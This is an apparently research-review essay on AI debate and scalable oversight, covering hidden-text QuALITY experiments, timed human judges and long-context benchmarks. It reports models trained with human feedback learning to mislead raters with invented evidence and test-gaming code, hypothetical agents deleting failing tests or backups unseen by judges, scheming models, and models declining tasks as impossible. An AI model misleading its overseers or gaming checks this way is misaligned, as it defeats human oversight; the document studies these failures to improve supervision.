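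Carro and colleagues criticise earlier work for using gaps that rest on a single factor, such as private information, access to tools or written reasoning. They prefer judges that are weaker in general, which they choose using public leaderboards, though they admit that this measure is limited. A smaller model is closer to a real weak supervisor, but results with such judges are mixed, and the experimenter cannot say exactly what the judge lacks. If debate fails to help, the judge may have missed a fact, lost track of the argument or been persuaded by a confident tone. A failure is easier to explain when the experimenter removes only one thing at a time.

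The effect of truncating the story depends on where the cut falls. One paragraph is often enough to answer a QuALITY question, so a judge with half the story could answer some questions easily and would have to guess at others. The handicap would look moderate on average, even though it would be moderate for hardly any single question. The judge might also be confidently wrong if the cut removed a scene that overturns an earlier impression.

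If a judge model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, the debaters' arguments may supply the reasoning for it. Its accuracy could then rise even if the contest between the debaters contributed nothing. To check for this, the experimenter would also have to test the judge with a neutral explanation of about the same length. Taking away the judge's tools can also hide information from it. If the debaters can run a program and the judge cannot, only the debaters see the output, and the judge needs some way to check that they have reported it correctly.

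### Judges against the clock

Before anyone hid QuALITY stories from judges, debate researchers limited the time that judges had with them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had unlimited time to read the question and two possible answers. They then had 90 seconds with the whole story and the arguments, and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Clicking on a snippet took them to the highlighted passage in the story. This is quite close to the theory, in which the judge opens the record where a debater points.

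Workers saw the story alone, the story with snippets, or the story with both snippets and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers in the original QuALITY checks. Workers answered 68.0% of these correctly from the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Snippets also helped across the whole experiment, while adding arguments brought no clear further benefit. Almost a quarter of survey respondents said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

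The time limit was a poor way to control the size of the gap. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a smaller group and found virtually no difference in accuracy. In the main experiment, the typical worker finished before the timer ran out, after 69 seconds with the story alone and 57 seconds with everything. Workers who spent longer were no more accurate. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so they had a reason to work quickly whatever the limit. Parrish and colleagues also thought the limit made the task too artificial.

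A time limit also forces a judge who can see the story to divide the time between it and the debate. Two full-length arguments with three full-length snippets each together total 2,500 characters, or more than 400 words. Reading them at an ordinary pace would take about 90 seconds, leaving no time for the story. Hiding the story lets the judge spend all of the time on the debate.

The result may have been disappointing partly because the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments. They also gave judges more time, five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of the 32 they had tried out. Judges who saw the story and the snippets were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who had also read the arguments and counter-arguments.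 When the payment rules encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story and found that debate helped, but hiding the story was not the only change. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed the new result to the hidden story, longer debates, and judges being able to ask questions. The two designs also test debate differently. A judge who has five minutes with the story can learn a good deal from it, and debate has to add to that. In both timed experiments, judges without arguments still had the snippets, so the comparison measured what the arguments added to the evidence. The lack of a benefit there agrees with the later finding by Khan and colleagues that their model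 judge did best with quotations alone.

People under time pressure can also benefit from help other than debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people converse openly with an unreliable chat model while answering QuALITY questions under a time limit. These participants did better than either the model alone or people without the model.

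Time limits have been most informative in a study of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or just better at convincing people. They trained one model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answer, and another to write short programs. For each task, people rated the outputs that the model gave for 250 questions before and after the training. The 35 people who rated the QuALITY answers had three minutes with the story, the question and the model's argument. The ten computing students who rated programs had ten minutes for each one and could run the code on their own tests.

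The models' accuracy barely improved, but raters approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the training signal. The raters also got worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

| Task and training signal | Rating errors before training | Rating errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments from earlier debate research | 42.9% | 58.5% |
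| QuALITY, general user preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

On a choice between two answers, 58.5% is worse than chance. The training signal in that case was modeled on judgments collected by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had unlimited time but could not read the story. Raters who had the story for three minutes were still misled. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' simple tests but failed harder ones.

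An experiment with unlimited time would probably have missed much of this. The time limit was well chosen because real raters are also short of time. Companies pay them to get through many answers, so they cannot examine each one at leisure. Wen and colleagues could measure the damage only because QuALITY and the programming tasks came with known answers. This is the best evidence here that experimenters can learn something important about supervision by restricting people who could have done better.

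### Matching the handicap to the weakness

The same reasoning also limits what experiments with hidden text can show. A strong model that can't see the story can still detect contradictions, track who claimed what and discount a confident tone as well as before. Khan and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because trivial features of an argument could mislead weaker judges. A reliable judge makes sense for developing a debate procedure, but using one to predict how a weak supervisor would cope leaves out the failures that the experiment ought to include.

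Irving and colleagues were already concerned about such failures in 2018. They imagined a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, with a judge who does not know what most of the words mean. The debaters would have to narrow their dispute to a step that the judge could check, and even that step might involve unfamiliar concepts. In a story about Eddie's search for uranium, by contrast, any judge who sees the right lines will understand them.

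They also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other debater may be unable to change the judge's mind. Experiments that hide a fictional story exclude this problem by design, since no judge has a prior opinion about Teena's hike. Carro and colleagues instead arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false belief about the scientific topic under debate, then counted how many changed their minds in each direction. A study of prejudice needs judges who already hold such beliefs, and hiding a document from an open-minded judge doesn't create them.

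Hiding the text is a fair test when the supervisor's main disadvantage is a lack of facts. An AI agent that has spent a week working on a company's files knows things that its supervisor does not, even if the supervisor is just as clever. A debate between two such agents, with checkable extracts from the files, would resemble the QuALITY experiments fairly closely. The experiments would be a poor guide if the supervisor could read the files but not understand the code in them.

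Experimenters who use hidden text to represent a gap in ability would need to show that hiding text and lowering ability cause similar mistakes. They could test this by giving the same debates to a strong judge who can't see the story and a weaker judge who can, chosen to be equally accurate without a debate. If debate helped the strong judge much more, or the judges made mistakes on different questions, hiding the story would not be a good substitute for lower ability.

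## The case that long documents still exceed the judge

Experimenters hide a 7,000-token story from the judge to simulate a document that the judge cannot read. With some longer documents, such as a whole novel, a company's code or the record of an AI agent's work, a judge may struggle to rule on a claim even with the full text available. If so, longer context windows have increased the length at which judges struggle but have not solved the problem, and researchers could test debate on those documents without hiding anything. The answer depends on whether the judge is a model or a person and, for a model, on the kind of question it has to answer.

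### Finding a sentence and understanding a book

The simplest test of a long context window is to ask a model to find one odd sentence in a long document, as Anthropic did with *The Great Gatsby*. Leading models do this so well that developers have moved to harder versions. In OpenAI's multi-round co-reference test, a model reads a long artificial conversation containing several similar pieces of writing, such as poems on the same topic, and must reproduce a particular one, such as the second. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, Astra scored 100% with eight such pieces in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in conversations of up to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that the best models now rarely fail to find a passage in a long text.

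This weakens the case for debate on long documents. Much of the benefit of debate on QuALITY seems to come from someone finding the right passage, and a judge like Astra could probably find the relevant passage itself in a text more than a hundred times as long as a QuALITY story.

But finding a passage is only part of reading. As *Attention Flows* (2026) puts it, "retrieval is not comprehension". *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a well-known attempt to test comprehension. It has 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about 67 recent novels, one true and one false, written by people who had read the novel in question. In one pair, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. A reader who knows that the "key" is really a cure for a poison can tell which claim is true. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It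 scores a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would earn 25%.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* tested ten models in 2024 on pairs of true and false claims about books. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right, while human readers of the books found the task easy. The largest share of pairs required reasoning over the whole book, and models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current judges, though critics of long context windows still cite it.

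More recent evidence is more favourable to the models. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,124 questions about 103 full novels, with a median length of 228,000 tokens. A model wrote the questions from extracts of the books and plot summaries on Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, and a second model checked the answers by searching the web. To prevent models from relying on memory, the team deleted every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. After reading the whole novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 72.1%. The team checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might not score much above 95%.

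Most of the models with million-token context windows became less accurate as the novels grew longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. It was already available in mid-2025 and could correctly answer about four in five questions on a whole novel, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models cannot understand long texts. The questions came from plot summaries, though, so they probably concern the main events more often than the small details that might decide a dispute between two debaters.

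Scores are lower on more varied material. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions on documents, dialogues, code and data, with texts from 8,000 to 2 million words. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads its public table with 63.3%, where guessing would give 25%, but the newest entries date from July 2025. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62% of a subset of these questions correctly, on texts of 90,000 to 128,000 tokens. That subset had only 50 questions, so chance alone could shift the figure by more than ten points in either direction, which is too much to tell from these scores whether models improved over the year.

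Factors other than length also affect these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the longest texts in *LongBench v2* than on the medium-length ones, which Bai and colleagues attribute to differences between the tasks at each length. Some questions are hard for a model at any length, and a judge that fails on one of them has a gap in ability, whatever the size of its context window.

### Combining facts from across a text

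Current models have more trouble when the answer depends on many parts of a document. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Its synthetic half joins many short texts, such as reviews to be labeled positive or negative, and gives each a date and a user. The model must then work out which label is most common, which user has the most texts of some kind, or whether the balance of labels changed after a certain date. Any single text is easy to label, but the model has to label nearly all of them and keep count.

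The other half uses transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, in which players make up a story together and roll dice to decide what happens. An episode averages 55,000 tokens. Fans of the show had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, which gave the researchers reliable answers to questions about them. The transcripts mix these facts with jokes, arguments about the rules and later corrections, so a model cannot simply process each line separately.

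Scores fall significantly as the input grows, and most of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Accuracy also declined with length in two other recent tests, *LongNovel* (2026) and *General Decision Models* (2026):

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongNovel* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% at 16,000 tokens | 67.0% at 100,000 tokens |
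| *General Decision Models* | Jev | 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | 74.5% at about 20,000 tokens |

Bertsch and colleagues also gave the models the correct label for every text. This raised scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant texts and adding them up. But part of the decline had little to do with understanding. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro used up its whole reasoning allowance on 45% of the questions and returned no answer. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, often describing the task as impossible, and answered 52.8% of those correctly. A judge that returns no verdict is useless, but a developer could probably fix this more easily than a failure to follow the text.

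Newer models still score well below 100%. *LongHarness Bench* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 synthetic questions of 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4's performance on the same kind of question began to fall once the document passed 40,000 tokens, although the model had scored near the maximum on RULER, an older, widely used test of long inputs. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists only the co-reference test under long context, so it is unclear how far Astra's near-perfect retrieval extends to questions like these.

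*LongNovel* comes closest to what a judge does. A model reads part or all of a novel and a summary of it, then has to detect false statements in the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 66.5% at 32,000 tokens and no lower at 100,000. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score at 32,000 tokens to 71.5%. The researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may slightly understate how well the models read. Even so, a judge that gets a quarter to a third of such cases wrong would have room to benefit from a debater who could point to the right scene. *LongSocialBench* (2026) shows similar room for help with long online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0% with the whole thread in view, and 66.7% when it reasoned step by step.

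The case is much weaker for a story of 7,000 tokens. Scores for the newest models on QuALITY are hard to find, but results at similar lengths are high. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks while controlling how much text it takes to describe the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks when that description took 8,000 tokens. Jev scored 93.5% at about the length of a QuALITY story, and it is designed to choose among fixed options, as a debate judge does.

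*General Decision Models* also found that Jev and two recent open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made the least use of evidence near the middle of texts between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens long. Some judges might therefore miss a decisive scene halfway through a story, but this weakness is small and shrinking, which makes it a poor basis for an oversight experiment. An experiment in which the text itself is hard for a model judge needs much longer documents, and questions that draw on many parts of them.

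### Material longer than any window

Some material does not fit into any context window. A large code base or the documents in a lawsuit can exceed a million tokens, and the records of AI agents can be longer still. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents worked through a long series of tasks for 16 to 59 hours at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra processed about 130 million tokens in one trial, and Claude Sonnet 5 processed just over a billion in another. These totals may count text again each time an agent reread it, in which case a supervisor would have much less to read. But even a hundredth of the largest total would fill ten windows of a million tokens.

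A judge has to handle such material in pieces. One common method is retrieval, in which a program searches the document and gives the model only the parts that seem relevant. Du and colleagues tested a simple version that cut each novel into chunks of 512 tokens and gave the model the three that seemed closest in meaning to the question. The model therefore read about 1,500 tokens of a book of more than 200,000. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 52.3% and differed little between strong and weak models, because no model could answer from a passage that the search had missed.

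Letting the model choose its own searches helped. With up to eight searches per question, the best model, Claude Opus 4, reached 64.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6% this way and 79.6% when it read the whole novel. Overconfident models tended to do worse at searching, probably because they stopped before they had found enough. Bertsch and colleagues found a similar loss when GPT-5 searched the game transcripts in up to five steps instead of reading them in full. It scored 16 points lower with one transcript and 18 points lower with two.

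A judge that relies on retrieval misses the text it had no reason to search for. In the debate about Teena and the uranium hunt, a search for "isotopes" would find Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. It might not find the earlier lines showing that the hike was over and the family had sat down to dinner, since those lines have nothing to do with isotopes. The judge would then have a real passage that seemed to support the false answer, and no sign that anything was missing.

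When an agent's context window fills up, software can replace the older part of the record with a short summary, a step called compaction, and repeat this each time the window fills. OpenAI acknowledges that each round can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. Its coding tool therefore lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows.

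Agents often manage well with summaries. *You don't need long context* (2026) limited the context windows of two models and compacted their records whenever the windows were nearly full. On one set of long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well at every limit as without compaction. Claude Opus 4.5 improved at every limit except the tightest, 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2 points. Its largest gain on that set was 4.8 points, and it gained 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The models usually wrote more text overall when they had to compact.

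This is good evidence that an agent can do without most of its history. But an agent needs only what helps with its next step, and it can often reopen a file or rerun a command if it has forgotten something. A judge may want to know whether the agent deleted a failing test on the first morning, and a summary written to help finish the task need not include that. The agent under suspicion may also have written the summary. A judge could avoid these problems only by going back to the original record, which is too long for it to read.

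A more recent method lets a model divide the reading among copies of itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the long text in a programming environment instead of placing it in the window. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, sends some of those parts to further copies with a narrower question, and works from their replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the method as

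RLM(*q*, *C*) = *M*(*q*, RLM(*q*₁, *C*₁), RLM(*q*₂, *C*₂), …)

where *M* is an ordinary call to the model, *q* is the question, *C* is the whole text, and each *q*ᵢ is a narrower question about a part *C*ᵢ. The top-level call receives the answers about the parts, and no call ever sees the whole.

Zhang and colleagues report that the recursive method worked on inputs more than ten times longer than the model's window. With GPT-5, it beat compaction by a median of 26% across four kinds of long task. In *LongHarness Bench*, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the synthetic Oolong questions from 64% to 78%, at more than five times the cost of direct reading. A simpler coding agent scored 86% for less than a third of the cost of direct reading. On the *LongBench v2* subset, however, the recursive method and direct reading both scored 62%, and the other methods were all within 6 points of that.

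Differences in how easily the work divides would explain these results. The synthetic Oolong questions concern a list of separate items, so a program can have the model label each one and then count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues anticipated this and added the game transcripts partly because they don't divide as neatly. A line in an episode may refer to an event two hours earlier, and a player may later take back an action that a copy of the model reading only the first scene would have counted.

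A judge using this method therefore misses connections between distant passages unless the top-level model checks for them. Suppose an agent reports on one page that a backup exists and deletes it 3,000 pages later. Two copies reading those pages separately may each report that nothing is wrong. Combining the replies can also lose information. On a task of finding the most common words in a text, the model described in *Trained Agentic Context Management* chose a merging method that discarded some partial results, and it did worse as longer documents diluted the common words with filler. Adding more layers of copies may not help. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried to reproduce the method with two open models and found that deeper layers led to redundant calls, answers in the wrong format and long delays.

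A document can be too long for a model judge to read well, but a debate also requires debaters who can read it better than the judge can. If all three are the same model and the record runs to 100 million tokens, the debaters cannot take in the whole record either, and the judge gains only what their separate searches happen to find. An experimenter can give the debaters an advantage by using a weaker judge or by allowing them far more computation to search the record. A debater also has a natural advantage when it is the agent that did the work and has kept good notes.

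### Human reading time

The argument is much stronger for human judges, whose reading speed has not increased as context windows have grown. At 240 words a minute, a person reads a 7,000-token story in about 22 minutes, but a million tokens, or 750,000 words, take about 52 hours, which is six and a half eight-hour days without a break. The shortest of the agent trials in *Continual Learning Exam* lasted 16 hours and had a token count of about 131 million. A person working full time would need more than three years to read that much text.

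A human judge can usually understand a long document but lacks the time to read it. *LongBench v2* gives some idea of how this affects accuracy. Bai and colleagues gave human experts the documents and a search tool, and let them answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. The experts were right 53.7% of the time, almost ten points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person can read about 3,600 words in 15 minutes, which is less than half of the shortest document in the set. In *NoCha*, people who had already read the novels could easily tell true claims from false ones.

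Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, raised this problem in 2024, after Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could take in a million tokens. He observed that developers were beginning to build systems with abilities that are hard for people to oversee, such as answering questions about inputs that long. But developers were still not using debate or similar methods, and Google's report on the model mentioned only ordinary training on human feedback. Dai asked whether this was good or bad news.

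The hopeful reading was that people had rated answers only about long texts they already knew, since reading varied million-token inputs from scratch would cost too much, and that the model had generalized to texts nobody had checked. The other reading was that developers had not taken the problem seriously enough to invest in better oversight, or that better methods were too expensive or did not work. Dai became less hopeful after reading a comment by someone who claimed to have done early feedback work on Gemini. The comment said that larger models exploit weaknesses in the learned measure of human preferences more than smaller ones do. Another commenter doubted this, citing research that contradicted it, and added that exploiting such a measure is largely separate from failing on unfamiliar inputs.

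Dai also relayed reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro had missed a mention of an iPhone 15 that someone had inserted into a book. Astra's scores suggest that the best models have since largely overcome this weakness, but Dai's question about who checks the answers is still open.

In the most detailed reply, a commenter suggested that developers might pay for careful checking. They thought that after plenty of training on short texts, a model might need only about 1,000 examples with long ones. A budget of $2 million would allow $2,000 per example, or about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Alternatively, 100 skilled employees could each check ten examples, at five days per example, and finish in 50 days. The commenter doubted that anyone had begun to do this. They guessed that developers were in effect relying on models to carry good behaviour over from short texts to long ones.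 They warned that this would cause serious trouble if a model was scheming, meaning that it behaved well in training to pursue other aims later.

The reply is right that a large company can afford to check a limited number of examples, but its figures are optimistic for million-token inputs. In ten hours a person can read about 192,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the text, and even five eight-hour days are less than the 52 hours needed to read it once. At the commenter's implied rate of $200 an hour, reading all 1,000 texts in full would cost over $10 million. Raters could save time by searching, or by working only on texts they already knew, such as their own company's code, but the checks would then cover an unrepresentative set of texts. The plan also covers only training, so it wouldn't help a user who wants to know whether an answer about a particular million-token file is correct.

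Another commenter expected human raters to become less important anyway, because chatbots could compare the answers themselves while people wrote instructions and made occasional spot checks. This is the obvious objection to the argument from reading time, since a person need not read the document if a model can. A supervisor could give the million tokens to a second model and ask whether the first model's answer is right. For many everyday purposes this is sensible, and the results on whole novels suggest that it would often work.

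The supervisor then has to trust the second model. If it is reliable and can read the text, it can serve as the judge, and a debate adds little. If it is a copy of the model under supervision, it may share that model's mistakes or its reasons for hiding something. An older or smaller model may be easier to trust, but it is likely to read less well, and a model that misjudges a third of the summaries of a long novel would itself need supervision. The supervisor also can't check the second model's report by whether it sounds right. The hurried raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often approved false answers that came with well-chosen evidence from the story.

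A supervisor can check some of a reader model's claims without reading the whole document. If the model quotes a passage, a program can find it, and the supervisor can read the surrounding page in a few minutes. Omissions are much harder to catch. *Attention Flows* compared summaries of novels by people and by models, and found that the models differed systematically in the parts of the story they drew on. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the chapter that matters to the supervisor, who would have no quotation to look up.

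This gives debate a more plausible use than it has with a short story. A second model that has read the same file, and is rewarded for finding fault, could point to the missing chapter. The person would then need to read only that chapter, much as the judge in the theory of debate checks only the step in dispute. This person would be like the human judges in the QuALITY experiments, except that they could open the document and read the lines around a quotation. But the debaters would have to find the important chapter among a million tokens and understand how it relates to the rest, and models are still much less reliable at this than at finding a sentence.

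## What debate adds once the judge can read the document

Judges that can't read the text usually do better with debate than with no help. In the two debate studies that also gave the same judges the text, reading it worked better than debate every time. Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons should be used to evaluate debate.

### Accuracy on QuALITY with and without the story

Khan and colleagues measured every baseline for GPT-4-Turbo and most of them for people.

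| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89%, borrowed from an earlier study |

For the model, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 = 0.62

The same calculation for consultancy gives 6 ÷ 44.5, or 0.13. The main comparison used only 47 questions, so chance could shift the accuracy after debate by about 12 points either way. But the team also ran the procedures on 400 questions and found a share of about 60%, so the estimate is fairly reliable.

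GPT-4-Turbo was wrong on 24.4% of questions after a debate, more than three times its 7.5% error rate when it read the story. Khan and colleagues raised the judge's accuracy on debates by about 4 points by taking a majority of three verdicts, and by about 6 points by showing it a few example debates with the right answers. Neither gain comes near to closing the 17-point gap, and a judge that reads the story could use similar techniques.

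For human judges, debate recovered between 0.70 and 0.97 of the accuracy gap, depending on the accuracy assumed for readers with the full text. The higher figure, (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), uses the 89% that Pang and colleagues reported for different readers answering different questions. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so the original readers scored 100% on these questions by construction. Using 100% instead gives 0.70. The original readers also had to choose among four answers, while the debate judges chose between two, which is easier.

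One difference works in the other direction, since the 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote and the 88% is the average for individual judges. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same debate question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Debate probably brought these judges most of the way to a reader's accuracy, but the borrowed 89% is not enough to establish how far.

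The confidence that human judges stated with each verdict also helped show which verdicts to trust. When the team discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A supervisor could settle these questions by debate and read the story only for the rest. This would work less well with a model judge, because GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. When it changed its verdict after the team swapped the order of the answers, it was still more than 98% confident in a quarter of cases.

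Researchers at Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2023, with versions of Claude 2 as debater and judge. Each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The team trained the debater to win and the judge to pick the right answer, then tested them on 500 new questions. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored 67.2% before its own training and 67.0% after. That is well above chance, so this judge must have picked some answers based on their wording or its memory of the stories.

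The Anthropic team was not trying to match the accuracy of a judge who could read the story, and thought this unlikely without training the judge. Even if a judge who could read the story had been right every time, the trained judge would have recovered (77.7 − 67.0) ÷ (100 − 67.0), or about a third, of the accuracy gap. The same calculation for the untrained judge gives 0.18. Training seems to help, which suggests that experiments with untrained judges understate what debate can do.

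### Reading against debate on three tasks

QuALITY is only one set of questions, and Kenton and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and the consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each argument Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive.

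In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, along with a quote checker. These tasks used QuALITY; BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia passages; and the GPQA science questions, where the "article" was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The other six tasks hid nothing from the judge, so they test gaps in ability.

All four judges were most accurate when they read the article. For the three stronger judges, debate came second, ahead of consultancy and the no-text baseline. Gemma 7B, the judge that most needed help, got some benefit from the article. But it did no better after a debate than it did with no text and no help, even though the debaters were two copies of a much stronger model.

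The three tasks are not equally fair tests of debate. The explanation in the GPQA task tells the judge how to reach the right answer, so it nearly gives the answer away. Kenton and colleagues also point out that models often know the facts in BoolQ already, so the article may be unnecessary. QuALITY is the fairest of the three, and reading the article beat debate there too. None of the articles was long enough to be difficult for a modern judge.

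Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a clear advantage over the no-text baseline, and ideally accuracy as high as that of a judge with the article. They conclude that their results as a whole show neither, because debate helped little or not at all on the tasks that hid nothing from the judge. They remain optimistic about debate, partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. Khan and colleagues had already found some evidence that training judges helps. After they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 debates between people, labeled with the correct answers, it judged about as well as Claude 2.1, a stronger model.

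### Newer judges with and without the source

The judges in both studies are now old, and a more capable judge might spot false claims without seeing the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* with three later models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their study contains no debates. Each model checked the same text for errors twice with the same instructions, once with the source that the text was supposed to follow and once without it.

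On one test, the judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims had support in a document. Kumar and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. On another test, RAGTruth, the judges marked the errors in answers that models had written from retrieved passages. Its score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

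| Measure, lowest to highest of the three judges | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on claims | 56.5% to 58.7% | 77.5% to 79.5% |
| F1 on RAGTruth | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| Share of an error-free answer that the judge marked as wrong | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |

On both tests, the best judge without the source did worse than the worst judge with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet without the source, the three models' balanced accuracies were within 2.2 points of each other. Kumar and colleagues caution that three judges cover a narrow range and do not establish a limit on what a judge can infer. Still, the result supports the claim that better judges will not quickly close the gap, which is one argument made for hidden-text tests. It also gives developers a good reason to provide the source whenever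 they can, because that helped far more than paying for a better judge.

The same study suggests a simpler alternative to debate. On RAGTruth questions, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the team had set in advance. A program chose the sentences without any debate, whereas in the 2023 debates between people, two debaters chose the extracts the judge saw, about 3.5% of the story. Simple search did much worse on whole novels, so this alternative works best when the evidence resembles the claim.

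Giving the judge the source did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, and Kumar and colleagues think the judge was unable to use a source of that length. A full-text baseline therefore shows how well a particular judge uses a document, and a judge that made full use of the same document might do far better.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model acts on the judge's complaints. On an instruction-following test, the model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After one round of feedback from a judge that had seen neither the instructions nor the requirements, its answers met 70%. When the model was asked to revise without feedback, they met 87%. That judge knew less than any judge in a debate experiment, but answers also got worse on a question-answering test where the judge saw the question and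 lacked only the source material. Training a model on the verdicts of an uninformed judge might therefore make the model worse, so it matters whether debate informs the judge well enough.

The study is a preprint from a company, Hosho, and its results need independent checking. The team wrote down its predictions before most of the runs but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the timing. By the team's own count, only 32 of the 81 predictions it tested met their targets. The comparison of claims with and without the source is among the study's more reliable results because it uses existing human labels and a simple score.

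### What it proves to beat a judge without the text

A judge that hears a debate about a hidden story gets information about the story that a judge answering alone lacks. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. If debate beats the no-text baseline, the gain may come entirely from that information rather than from the contest between the debaters. Khan and colleagues' finding that the judge did best with quotations alone makes this a serious possibility.

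Comparing debate with consultancy does not solve the problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, point out that debate's advantage over consultancy just shows that it is better to hear both sides every time than to hear only the wrong side half the time.

Judge accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a model chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it, the judge would score well with no oversight, because today's models usually choose the right answer. Kenton and colleagues ran something close to this on their three tasks with articles. They let the consultant choose its answer, and it was right on 88% of the questions. Judges were more accurate with this consultant than in debates where one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often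 in a debate. If future models choose wrong answers more often, or do so on purpose, how often judges notice wrong answers will matter more than their average accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability *p*(true). In another run the same model argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving the false answer a probability *p*(false). The agent score difference is

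log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

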